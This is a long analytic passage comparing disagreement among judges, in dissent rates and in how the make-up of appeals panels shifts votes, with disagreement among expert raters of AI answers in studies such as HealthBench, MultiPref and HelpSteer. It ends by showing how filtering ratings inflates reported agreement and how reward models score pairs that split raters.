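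The interviews cannot show how common this behavior is, and judges may be too quick to suspect their colleagues' motives. The term "separate opinions" also covers concurrences and objections to a court's refusal to rehear a case, so their increase does not contradict the earlier fall in the dissent rate. Still, a judge who wants attention may dissent in a case that would otherwise have been unanimous. Larsen and Devins also describe a more constructive use of dissent, in which a judge who might dissent has leverage over the majority, which can lead to a compromise. The disagreement then affects the opinion, and sometimes the result, without adding to the dissent rate.

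### Which disputes reach a court

Most disputes never reach a judge's decision, and those that do are not typical. Suppose a supplier sues a customer for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both think the supplier has a 90 percent chance of winning, the supplier expects to end up with $75,000 after costs, and the customer expects to pay $105,000. Any settlement between those amounts would leave both better off. They have a reason to go to trial only if

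(supplier's estimate − customer's estimate) × $100,000 > $30,000.

The supplier's estimate of its chances must therefore be more than 30 percentage points above the customer's. Such a gap is more likely when the law or the facts are unclear.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein made this kind of reasoning famous in a 1984 article. Taken to its limit, it implies that courts should see mostly hard cases, but many judges say the opposite. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee review the research since then and find a large body of evidence that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes. They find only modest support for Priest and Klein's more specific prediction that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of trials.

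The well-supported part of the theory is compatible with the judges' estimate. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 disputes are hard, and that an appeals court hears half of the hard ones and one in twenty of the easy ones. It then hears 50 hard cases and 495 easy ones, so about 91 percent of its cases are easy, even though hard disputes were ten times as likely to reach it. Easy cases can get there because some people are overconfident, or because a convicted prisoner has little to lose by appealing. The real proportions are unknown, and voting records can at best set bounds on them.

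The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases. In the 2012 data, the justices mentioned a conflict among federal appeals courts in about 22 percent of the cases for which this information was available. Those cases raised questions that had already divided judges, so a high dissent rate in them is unsurprising and is weak evidence about legal questions in general. Vladeck, who writes about the Court, makes a similar criticism of a study by Donnelly and Leib, which concluded that ideology had not predetermined the outcome in 77 of 87 cases. He accepts their analysis of those cases but objects to drawing broader conclusions about the Court without considering how cases reach it.

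Dissent rates can also change quickly. In the term that began in 2013, the Supreme Court's rate fell to its lowest level since 1940, according to Sunstein. American law had probably not suddenly become clearer. Similarly, a developer can raise the disagreement rate in a dataset by sending experts only the pairs that divided other raters, or lower it by removing those pairs.

### How difficult a case feels

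Researchers can also find out whether cases are hard by asking the people who decide them. Brian Sheppard, Michael Coenen and Andrew Moshirnia did this in *Judicial Perceptions of Legal Difficulty*, which the research index RePEc lists in the March 2026 issue of the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. In two studies, one with laypeople and one with judges, participants decided cases and rated their difficulty. The researchers compared these ratings with how the votes split.

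In both groups, people in a large majority found a case easier on average than people in a small majority, while people in a small minority found it harder than people in a large minority. If 90 of 100 judges choose one side, for example, those 90 will tend to rate the case as easy and the other ten will tend to rate it as difficult. So when a judge finds a case unusually hard, nearly all of that judge's colleagues may reject the judge's answer rather than split evenly.

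This finding gives the judges' estimate some support, because when a case feels easy to one judge, other judges would often agree on it. But a popular answer is not necessarily correct. If a developer asks raters how confident they are, and one chooses B but calls the pair difficult, the developer should not assume that the vote is close to even, since most other raters may find A an easy choice. The finding describes averages, however, and a minority can also be confident, as Justice Stevens was in *Wygant*.

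### Splits without hard questions

Mistakes alone could produce a dissent rate as high as the Supreme Court's. Suppose every case has a right answer, and each of nine justices independently finds it 90 percent of the time. At least one justice would be wrong in 61 percent of cases, almost exactly the share in which the Court has a dissent. Yet the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Fewer than 1 percent of cases would then end in a 5–4 split, and the real figure is much higher, so this is not a realistic picture of the Court, but the dissent rate alone would not show that.

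Judges can also agree on a question that has no right answer. If the law leaves open whether an electric scooter is a vehicle banned from a park, three judges may all rule against the scooter because they value quiet parks. Another panel might unanimously allow it. Raters could likewise agree on which answer is better because they all prefer longer answers.

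## How the make-up of a court panel changes its decisions

If one panel of judges would ban an electric scooter from the park and another would allow it, the outcome depends on which panel hears the case. Researchers can measure how often this happens in the US courts of appeals, because those courts assign most cases to three judges drawn more or less at random from a larger group. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, call this "an extraordinary natural experiment".

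Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 job discrimination appeals, some to panels of three men and the rest to panels that include a woman. Apart from luck, the employees' claims should be equally strong in both groups. If the men on the mixed panels vote for the employee more often, the likely cause is the woman sitting with them. Researchers can estimate this average effect, but they can't tell which cases it changed because they never see the same case go before both kinds of panel.

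Judges and cases are not assigned to panels entirely at random. Kastellec (2013), in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, notes that judges in some circuits can trade places, and that a case may return to a panel that has already heard it. Even random assignment would not separate a judge's race from other characteristics, such as party. In Kastellec's data, Democratic appointees cast about 90 percent of the Black judges' votes but only 40 percent of the other judges' votes, so a panel with a Black judge usually has a Democratic appointee too. To separate race from party, researchers match each vote cast alongside a Black judge with a vote from a panel that had no Black judge but was otherwise as similar as possible, then compare the two groups of votes.

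### A new vote or a changed vote

A new judge on a three-judge panel can change a result by voting differently from the judge they replace, or by changing how the other two vote. Suppose Republican appointees side with employees in 30 percent of cases and Democratic appointees in 70 percent, and each judge decides independently. A panel of three Republican appointees will rule for the employee in about 22 percent of cases. If a Democratic appointee replaces one of them, the figure rises to about 38 percent, even though the other two judges vote as before.

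Researchers test whether the newcomer also influences colleagues by looking at the votes of the two judges who stayed. If those two judges now side with employees in 40 percent of cases instead of 30, the panel will rule for the employee in about 50 percent.

Because raters usually work alone, replacing one of them changes the count only through the new rater's own vote.

### The president who appointed the judge

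*Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (Revesz, 1997) studied challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the federal appeals court in Washington. Industry groups argued that the agency had gone too far, and environmental groups argued that it had not gone far enough. Judges should normally defer to an agency in such cases. Appel (2019) points out that this ought to make the results politically neutral.

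*The Identity of the Judge*, a draft textbook chapter, reports Revesz's finding that in one period beginning in 1986, Republican appointees voted against the EPA in 44 percent of industry challenges and Democratic appointees in 26 percent. When environmental groups sued, Republican appointees voted against the EPA 32 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 61 percent. The differences ran in the same direction in all ten periods he examined, but were statistically significant in only two periods for industry challenges and six for environmental ones.

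Harry Edwards, then the court's chief judge, wrote a scathing reply. He complained that Revesz had left out unpublished decisions, which are almost always unanimous, but Revesz had searched for them. Edwards also argued that the judges usually reach principled decisions, helped by their collegiality. *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review* (Beim and Kastellec, 2014) cites Revesz and later researchers for the finding that judges become more likely to vote liberally with each Democratic appointee who sits with them. This finding is compatible with Edwards's argument, because judges who listened to one another's arguments could produce that pattern.

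Sunstein and colleagues looked for party differences in many other areas of law. They predicted that judges would vote more in line with their party when they sat with two appointees of their own party, and less so with two from the other. The prediction held in areas including affirmative action, sex discrimination, sexual harassment and disability. The project grew into a book covering 6,408 published decisions. In its opening chapter, *Studying Judges with Numbers* (2006), they also conclude that the law constrains judges even in hard cases.

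The differences between panels can be large. Kastellec found that in 182 appeals over affirmative action programs from 1971 to 2008, panels of three Democratic appointees upheld the program 75 percent of the time, and panels of three Republican appointees 33 percent. Beim and Kastellec studied death penalty appeals from 1983 to 2012 and estimated a gap of 28 percentage points between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels. Only prisoners whose panels had three Democratic appointees had close to an even chance of relief.

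Party doesn't always affect judges' decisions, though. *The Identity of the Judge* describes a study by Orley Ashenfelter, Theodore Eisenberg and Stewart Schwab of civil rights and prisoner cases in three federal trial districts in 1981. They included settlements and unpublished rulings, and found no reliable difference between Republican and Democratic appointees. Most of those cases were probably routine, and party seems to matter mainly when the law gives judges some discretion.

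### Sex and race

In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), Boyd, Epstein and Martin used votes that Sunstein's team had collected in 13 areas of law. In 12 of them, including abortion, affirmative action and sexual harassment, they found no consistent difference between male and female judges, and no sign that men voted differently when they sat with a woman. The exception was sex discrimination at work, where women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to vote for the employee. Men were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so if a woman was on the panel, which for a man of average ideology was an increase of almost 85 percent over his usual rate.

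Researchers who run 13 independent tests at the usual 5 percent standard have nearly an even chance of at least one false positive. The influence on men is unlikely to be a false positive, because the estimate is more than four times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The evidence for a difference between men's and women's own votes is weaker, because that estimate is only about twice its standard error and was not significant in the unmatched data after the researchers adjusted for ideology and other factors. They also had few votes in some other areas, such as 149 on campaign finance, so they could have missed a moderate effect there.

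Kastellec found a larger effect for race. Panels with at least one Black judge upheld affirmative action programs in 27 of 30 cases (90 percent), while panels without one did so in about 53 percent of 152 cases. A single Black judge cannot outvote two colleagues, but the colleagues also voted differently. Judges who were not Black voted to uphold the program 81 percent of the time when they sat with a Black colleague and 53 percent when they did not. After matching, the difference was still 25 to 30 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the 81 percent comes from only 58 votes.

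Newer studies find that a colleague's identity can matter, but differ on the kinds of cases in which it does. Hu (2018), in *Broadening Diversity on the Bench*, found that panels with a woman or a Black judge were more likely to reach liberal decisions overall, but not in cases specifically about sex or race. This is nearly the opposite of what Kastellec and Boyd et al. found. Hu also found that panels with a former prosecutor were less likely to rule for a criminal defendant. Kastellec (2020), in *Race, Context, and Judging on the Courts of Appeals*, returned to death penalty appeals and found that adding a Black judge to a panel substantially raised the prisoner's chance of relief, but only if the prisoner was Black.

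### Why two judges might follow one

Two judges can outvote a third, so they need a reason to give way. Researchers have proposed several reasons, and only some imply that a mixed panel makes better decisions.

| Explanation | Where the effect should appear | Is the mixed panel's decision better? |
|---|---|---|
| The lone judge threatens to expose a weak ruling | Where a higher court would side with the lone judge | It is closer to what the higher court wants |
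| The lone judge contributes information | Where the lone judge knows something relevant that the others don't | Yes, if the information is accurate and they use it well |
| The lone judge cares more, and the others avoid conflict | Where the lone judge feels strongly and the others do not | There is no particular reason to think so |

The threat explanation comes from a 1998 article by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, who also studied the court in Washington. Suppose two liberal judges and one conservative hear a case, and the higher court is conservative. The higher court cannot examine every decision closely, but a dissent would alert it that the majority may have departed from the higher court's precedents. The two liberals may therefore rule the conservative way to avoid a dissent that could get them overruled.

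Beim and Kastellec found some of what this explanation predicts. Judges on mixed death penalty panels almost never dissented when the panel ruled against the majority's usual leaning. This is weak evidence, because a lone judge who gets the result they want has no reason to dissent, however it came about. Stronger evidence comes from the full circuit courts, which were mostly conservative on the death penalty and were more likely to review a liberal decision with a dissent than a conservative one with a dissent. Kastellec also reports from earlier work that a lone judge from the other party had the most influence when both the full circuit and the Supreme Court shared that judge's leaning.

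The threat explanation does not fit the affirmative action cases nearly as well. Non-Black Republican appointees voted to uphold the program about 36 percent of the time when they sat with two others like themselves. That rate barely changed when a non-Black Democratic appointee replaced one of those colleagues, but it was 86 percent when the Democratic appointee was Black. Either Democratic appointee could have threatened to dissent, and the same higher courts would have read the dissent, so the threat alone does not explain why only the Black appointee had much influence.

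Boyd and colleagues favor the information explanation for how judges vote in sex discrimination cases. If female judges saw the world differently from men, their votes should differ in many areas of law. If they were acting as representatives of women, their votes should also differ on abortion and sexual harassment, but men would have no reason to follow them. Women's shared experience of working in a profession dominated by men could explain both why they vote differently on job discrimination and why men take their views seriously.

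But the same pattern would appear if female judges cared more about job discrimination than male judges did, and the men gave way to avoid an argument. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that men may have changed their votes for collegial or strategic reasons. It would help to know whether one man gives way as readily to two women, but their data had too few such panels to test this.

An experiment by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, which Kastellec describes, provides better evidence about the role of information. Sommers randomly assigned people to mock juries that had either no Black members or two Black members and four others. Each jury considered the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. The mixed juries talked for longer and discussed more of the evidence. Much of the improvement came from their non-Black members, who raised more facts and made fewer factual errors than members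 of the other juries. Making fewer errors is a sign of better deliberation, because a researcher can check them against the trial record, but it doesn't prove that the mixed juries reached better verdicts.

Sommers also asked jurors for a private verdict before they began to talk. Jurors who were not Black were already less likely to vote guilty if they were on a mixed jury, so seeing who else was on the jury had affected them. Justice Antonin Scalia described a similar effect on the Supreme Court, saying that Thurgood Marshall, its first Black member, "could be a persuasive force just by sitting there". A colleague's presence could make people more careful, but it could also make them worry about looking prejudiced, and only the extra care is a reason to trust the result.

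Kastellec considers a simpler version of conflict avoidance, in which judges go along with a colleague's vote to avoid the trouble of dissenting. He thinks the affirmative action cases are evidence against it, because if it were true, a lone Democratic appointee who was not Black should also have had some influence. That seems right if all Democratic appointees pressed their views equally hard. But if Black judges were more determined to win these cases, and their colleagues knew it, conflict avoidance could still explain the results.

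### The machine that predicts opinions

In 1941, the political scientist C. Herman Pritchett counted how often Supreme Court justices agreed in 89 divided cases. *The Identity of the Judge* reproduces his results. Hugo Black and William Douglas, both appointed by President Franklin Roosevelt, voted together in every case, while Douglas and the conservative James McReynolds agreed in only 24 percent. Pritchett reasoned that the justices had the same facts and similar legal training, so their disagreements must come from their own preferences and prejudices. If a judge's vote depends on who the judge is, the law may not determine the outcome of these cases, and they may have no right answer.

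The appeals court studies do not show that votes are very predictable. In the period from Revesz's study described above, a guess that every Democratic appointee would side with the environmental groups and every Republican appointee with the EPA would have been right for 61 percent of the Democratic appointees' votes and 68 percent of the Republican appointees'. Even if votes were perfectly predictable, that would not show that there is no right answer.

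Dworkin considers an extreme case in *No Right Answer?*, where players debate whether David Copperfield had an affair with Steerforth. A skeptical philosopher wants to show that their opinions come only from their personalities, tastes and histories. The philosopher builds a machine that takes in details of a player's blood chemistry and accurately predicts the player's answer to any question about the novel. There then seems to be no need to suppose that the players are responding to any fact about the story.

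Dworkin first doubts that the machine would work only on literary players. It might also predict what astronomers will say about the number of Jupiter's moons, and nobody would conclude from this that Jupiter has no particular number of moons. This seems to defeat the simple argument that if answers can be predicted, there is no right answer. People who are good at arithmetic are also highly predictable, because they get the right answer.

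Dworkin then supposes that the machine works on the players but not on astronomers. He accepts that this would be an important discovery, and that literary debate might not add to knowledge of the external world as astronomy does. But the players would still have reasons for their opinions, because they have been trained to reflect on the story and keep their judgments consistent. Saying that no player's reasons are better than another's is a claim about the novel, which the philosopher would have to defend by the standards of the game. Dworkin also asks what the players should do differently after hearing about the machine, and he sees no illusion to correct if the game serves its purpose and needs no reform.

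This second reply is less convincing for courts. A literary game can serve its purpose even if opinions depend on blood chemistry, but decisions about who is executed should not depend on it. Reforms such as larger panels or a rule that every panel include appointees of both parties might well be justified. Judges might also reasonably lose some confidence in their votes if they learned that they would have voted the same way whatever the statute said.

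If a judge's party fully determined a vote, the vote would be no evidence of what the law requires, but the law might still require one result. Similarly, a broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is perfectly predictable and gives no evidence of the temperature, but the room still has one. A skeptic who wants to show that the law doesn't require one result needs a separate argument, such as that the law is vague or that its rules conflict.

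### What a gap between panels can show

Kastellec says that he cannot tell whether panels with a Black judge are more likely to reach the right answer, because nobody has an independent measure of correctness in such cases. The same problem affects the results for sex discrimination. Imagine that researchers could show the same 100 appeals to an all-male panel and a mixed one. Both panels rule for the employee in 20 cases and for the employer in 67. In the other 13, the mixed panel rules for the employee and the all-male panel for the employer. At least four accounts fit these results:

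| What the law requires in the 13 disputed cases | Errors by the all-male panel | Errors by the mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| The employee wins all 13 | 13 | 0 |
| The employer wins all 13 | 0 | 13 |
| The employee wins 6 and the employer wins 7 | 6 | 7 |
| It leaves all 13 open | 0 | 0 |

The panels may also agree on the wrong result in some of the other 87 cases, which would add errors to both columns.

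The gap does rule something out. If every case had a right answer and both panels always found it, they would rule for employees equally often. So, as long as the two kinds of panel hear comparable cases,

gap ≤ all-male panel's error rate + mixed panel's error rate + share of cases left open.

The three terms on the right must add up to at least 13 percentage points in the example, and to at least 28 for the death penalty panels. So either judges fairly often miss the right answer in death penalty appeals, or many of those appeals were open, or both.

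Knowing the reason for the gap can help in choosing between these accounts. If the men on the mixed panel changed their votes because a colleague corrected a misreading of the evidence, the all-male panel probably made errors. If they did so to avoid an argument, the change is no reason to prefer the mixed panel's decision.

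## How often expert raters of AI answers disagree, and why

Experts rating the same AI answers agree much more in some studies than in others. In one study, three psychiatrists hardly agreed at all about AI replies to people in distress. In another, clinicians agreed well on whether chatbots handled the risk of suicide safely. Much of the difference seems to come from what the researchers asked.

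### Three psychiatrists

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), four AI models each answered 90 invented messages about mental health problems. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales and practice examples together. Working alone, each then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

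The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores due to real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. For all the factors together it was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters or from chance.

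Disagreement was greatest on answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a score was on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three scores. It was smallest on answers about attention deficit disorder, at 0.46 points. Jafari and colleagues stress that experts disagree most where mistakes are most dangerous. Experts do seem to disagree more about suicide than about attention deficit disorder, but the difference is modest and its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

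In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of good care. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt somebody, and usually passed it if it could not. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe answer a failure if its coldness made the person close the chat. C stressed that an answer suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores on average.

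The raters differed most over "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveys the limits of an AI system. C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which means the raters agreed less than they would by chance.

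Two raters can have a negative alpha just because one is stricter, so the negative alpha between A and C doesn't show that A liked the answers C disliked. Suppose that one psychiatrist gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. Alpha will be close to −1, although neither has ranked any answer above another, and both would call any pair of answers a tie. C's real scores were nearly this uniform. Judging by the boundaries scores alone, C would have had no preference in about 85 percent of all possible pairs of these answers. Low agreement on ratings therefore doesn't show how often the same experts would choose different answers in a comparison, which Jafari and colleagues did not test.

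They argue that further discussion could not resolve such differences, because one of the psychiatrists would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. "There's no blood test for a good response," B told them. This seems too pessimistic for disagreements about boundaries. A developer could add a rule that every answer must say it comes from an AI, and A could apply the rule while thinking it unnecessary. The evidence for the three philosophies is also thin, because each belongs to one person, who explained the scores after giving them. The description of the scales is inconsistent too. They say that 5 is the best score on every factor, so C's very high scores on the two harm factors should mean that C saw the least danger, but they interpret those scores as a sign that C saw the most.

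### Asking narrower questions

Clinicians can agree much better than this. VERA-MH is a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that, with an early version, individual clinicians gave the same rating only 48 percent of the time on how well a chatbot detected risk, and 36 percent of the time on whether it took appropriate action. The developers then narrowed the questions. In the later study, clinicians used a form with 30 items, accompanied by definitions and brief instructions (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). Their agreement was 0.77 after correction for chance (*VERA-MH*, 2026). The earlier percentages were not corrected for chance, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks, though the clinicians and conversations may have changed too.

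Two clinically trained raters also agreed well in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of AI emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it offered a new way to see the problem. They only had to describe the reply, not decide whether the user needed soothing.

Similarly, psychiatrists A and C would presumably agree on whether an answer contains the words "I am an AI", but they disagree about how much that matters. Narrow questions give a developer more consistent labels, but experts may be just as divided over how much each label should count.

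### Physicians and missing information

HealthBench, a public test of AI systems' medical answers, provides much more data. Physicians read an answer and marked whether it met a stated criterion, for example on referring emergencies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. Since 94 percent of cases had exactly two physicians, this is close to the chance that two randomly chosen physicians would disagree. They marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on 35 percent of cases, so kappa is about 0.36.

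Unlike the psychiatrists, few of these physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks. But this figure measures only overall strictness, so it would not reflect a split between two groups of physicians who passed equally many answers but different ones.

Missing information made more difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted many of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

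| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which raters split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

When a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, one doctor may picture a student before exams and another a 60-year-old who has been losing weight. Both could apply the same criterion carefully and still disagree about whether the answer should have urged the user to see a doctor. Psychiatrist B made the same point about rating replies: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

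Surprisingly, medical uncertainty made no difference to how often physicians disagreed, perhaps because HealthBench had them judge answers against specific criteria. Even if nobody knows which of two drugs works better, physicians can agree that an answer admits this. They might well disagree if they had to choose between an answer that recommends the first drug and one that recommends the second, so the finding may not carry over to preference pairs.

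Missing context also explains only about 3 percent of the variation in which cases physicians disagree on, and nothing else that Borgohain and Mariathas tried explains much more. Some disagreement may come from answers that are broadly plausible but leave something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians on Chinese medical cases, found that difficult answers were often of this kind. Physicians may also change their minds. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsies twice agreed with their earlier diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53 percent of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from physicians changing their minds.

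### Lawyers

Two older studies used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The first, *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), had two specialists in human rights law highlight the words in the facts of 40 cases that mattered to each of the 76 alleged violations. The average kappa between their highlighted words was 0.24.

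As with the physicians, missing information seems to have been part of the problem. The researchers had not said which allegations were main and which were secondary, and the lawyers said afterwards that this affected how they read a case. Kappa averaged only 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's own database, which were probably secondary, compared with 0.28 for the rest. The researchers also report that the highlights overlapped more when the two lawyers predicted different outcomes, but their description of how they coded the predictions implies the reverse. If the reported result is correct, it would mean that lawyers can point to the same facts and draw opposite conclusions.

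The second study, *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024), collected the court's votes on 17,604 allegations and found that about 7 percent were split. In chambers of seven judges, about 60 percent of the split votes had a single dissenter. As in American courts, some judges may have disagreed without dissenting. The researchers conclude that judges split mainly over the social and political setting of a case and less over unclear law. The evidence for this is weak. Votes were slightly more divided when the accused state was a well-established democracy. The paper also reports more division over vulnerable applicants, but its test statistic is too small to meet the usual 5 percent standard. Its only measure of unclear law was whether the court had listed a case as a "key case", which the court may do more readily when its judges agreed.

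In newer studies where lawyers judge text that AI systems produced or might produce, agreement ranges from almost none to nearly perfect. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged whether a simplified legal text kept the legal meaning of the original. They agreed 26 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.10, because two of them regularly differed from the other three. Such a consistent split suggests different readings of the task more than carelessness. The legal experts in *AIReg-Bench*, who had attended a training session, agreed much more closely.

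Two experts in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) agreed even more often. They scored an AI system's summaries of the issues in court judgments from 1 to 5, and gave identical scores 64 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the criterion. But there was little for them to disagree about. Their average scores for legal language, for example, were 4.89 and 4.79. Experts who both give two summaries a 5 may still disagree about which is better.

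Legal experts also agree more when asked smaller questions. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) split AI answers into separate pieces of information and had legal experts judge each one. Their agreement on correctness was 11 percent higher than when they scored whole answers.

### Opposite winners and identical rankings

Most of these experts rated answers one at a time. *Whose Gold?* examined direct comparisons in MultiPref, the dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers compared each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of pairs when a tie is counted as a separate label.

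To avoid breaking ties within a group, *Whose Gold?* focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers still gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent. In MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the test's creators and the experts they recruited gave different labels on 30.5 percent of 246 comparisons and picked opposite winners on 8.5 percent.

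The 9.2 percent amounts to about 265 pairs. If a divided group counts as a tie, these are the only reversals among the dataset's 10,461 pairs, or 2.5 percent. With another rule for breaking ties, the share rises to 29.8 percent. A developer who hears that experts "reverse" some share of crowd labels therefore needs to know how the researchers treated ties.

The reversals also don't prove that experts as a group judge differently from crowd workers. If every rater, expert or crowd worker, had an 82 percent chance of choosing A on every pair, two raters would both choose A 67 percent of the time and both choose B 3 percent of the time. With two raters in each group, the groups would then choose opposite winners on about 9 percent of the pairs where each group was unanimous, by chance alone.

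Despite these disagreements, experts and crowd workers ranked the six AI models in MultiPref in the same order. A ranking depends on averages, where reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose experts prefer model X's answer to model Y's on 550 of 1,000 prompts, and crowd workers reverse 46 of X's wins and 46 of Y's. X still wins on 550 prompts, even though the two groups disagree on 92.

A reward model learns from each pair what kind of answer should get a high score, so reversed labels can affect what it learns even when they don't change the ranking. If the crowd workers reversed labels at random, training on many similar pairs would largely average out the reversals. But suppose they reversed 46 medical pairs because Y's answer sounded more confident, and 46 legal pairs because X's did. The ranking would stay the same, but a reward model trained on their labels would learn to score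 confident answers higher than one trained on the experts' labels would.

*Whose Gold?* did not train any reward models, so this effect remains a prediction. It tested three AI judges, and each agreed with the crowd majority about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. The ranking was stable partly because of luck and partly because there were only six models. Two of them were so close that they had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the estimated chance that at least one would change position is 86 percent.

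### What raters split over

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 US raters were not subject specialists. The paper counted a pair as split if raters favored different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were split and weighted kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, 24 percent were split and weighted kappa was 0.389.

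The researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes, and three of the researchers checked the list on 50 more pairs. The shares add up to more than 100 percent in each dataset because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | What raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | How to read an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
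| Style | Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the AI is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Whether to refuse or comply | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Another user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer described what a PostgreSQL database does, and the other showed a command prompt ready for input.

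Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not raters' errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) goes further, citing the study as showing that fewer than a quarter of split pairs reflect pure rater error. The table cannot establish that, because it records how the answers differed, and the researchers inferred from those differences what had influenced the raters. A rater who skims two answers and picks the longer one has been influenced by length but may also have missed a mistake. The "errors" row counts faults in the AI's answers, not in the raters' judgment.

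The table still gives developers reason to doubt that split votes are mostly random mistakes. If length or layout divides raters in many pairs, their disagreement will follow patterns that a reward model can learn. An instruction about length might get raters to agree on many of these pairs, but it would impose one taste on every user.

### Large score gaps on split pairs

An ideal reward model would score two answers close together when raters disagree about which is better, and far apart when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard reward models do this, using 500 pairs of answers per dataset that were kept out of training.

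One reward model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged helpfulness scores, scored pairs on which raters strongly disagreed more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly favored different answers, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

The researchers then tried to use the score gap to detect split pairs. Given one strongly split pair and one agreed pair, both chosen at random, the method guesses that the pair with the smaller gap is the split one. With a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels, this guess is right about 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual vote instead lowered the figure to 44 percent.

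That second result is a reason for caution about soft labels. In theory, a reward model trained on all the votes learns a reward gap of 0.85 for a pair that splits raters 70-30. But for a new pair, it has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree. With at most five votes on each of about 10,000 pairs, the model probably had too little data to learn to do this.

### How labeling practice raises agreement

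Developers often publish much higher agreement figures than these, partly because of how they collect and select the ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this process unusually openly. When raters first scored answers for helpfulness, weighted kappa was 0.465. The team then clarified the guidelines for borderline cases and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. If the first three raters differed widely on a sample, it also called in two more and kept the three scores that agreed best. After these changes, kappa rose to 0.706. The team then discarded the roughly 10 percent of samples whose remaining scores were more than 2 points apart, and kappa reached 0.791. By the end, the team and its contractor had excluded about half of all the annotations.

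Clearer guidelines may well have helped people rate more accurately, but the other steps would raise kappa even if nobody's judgment had improved. Suppose raters choose between A and B by tossing a coin, and a developer asks three of them, adds two more if the three disagree, and keeps the three votes that agree best. The dataset will show perfect agreement, because any five votes for two options include at least three for the same one.

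In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied similar filters to comparisons by more than 6,400 people. Those who judged science and programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience. Kappa after filtering was 0.890. The team attributes this to the filters, careful recruitment and quality control, but gives no figure for agreement before filtering, so it's unclear how much the specialists agreed to begin with. It excluded pairs with large disagreements because the task might be "overly subjective" or the raters might have missed something important, but the filter doesn't distinguish between these two very different reasons.

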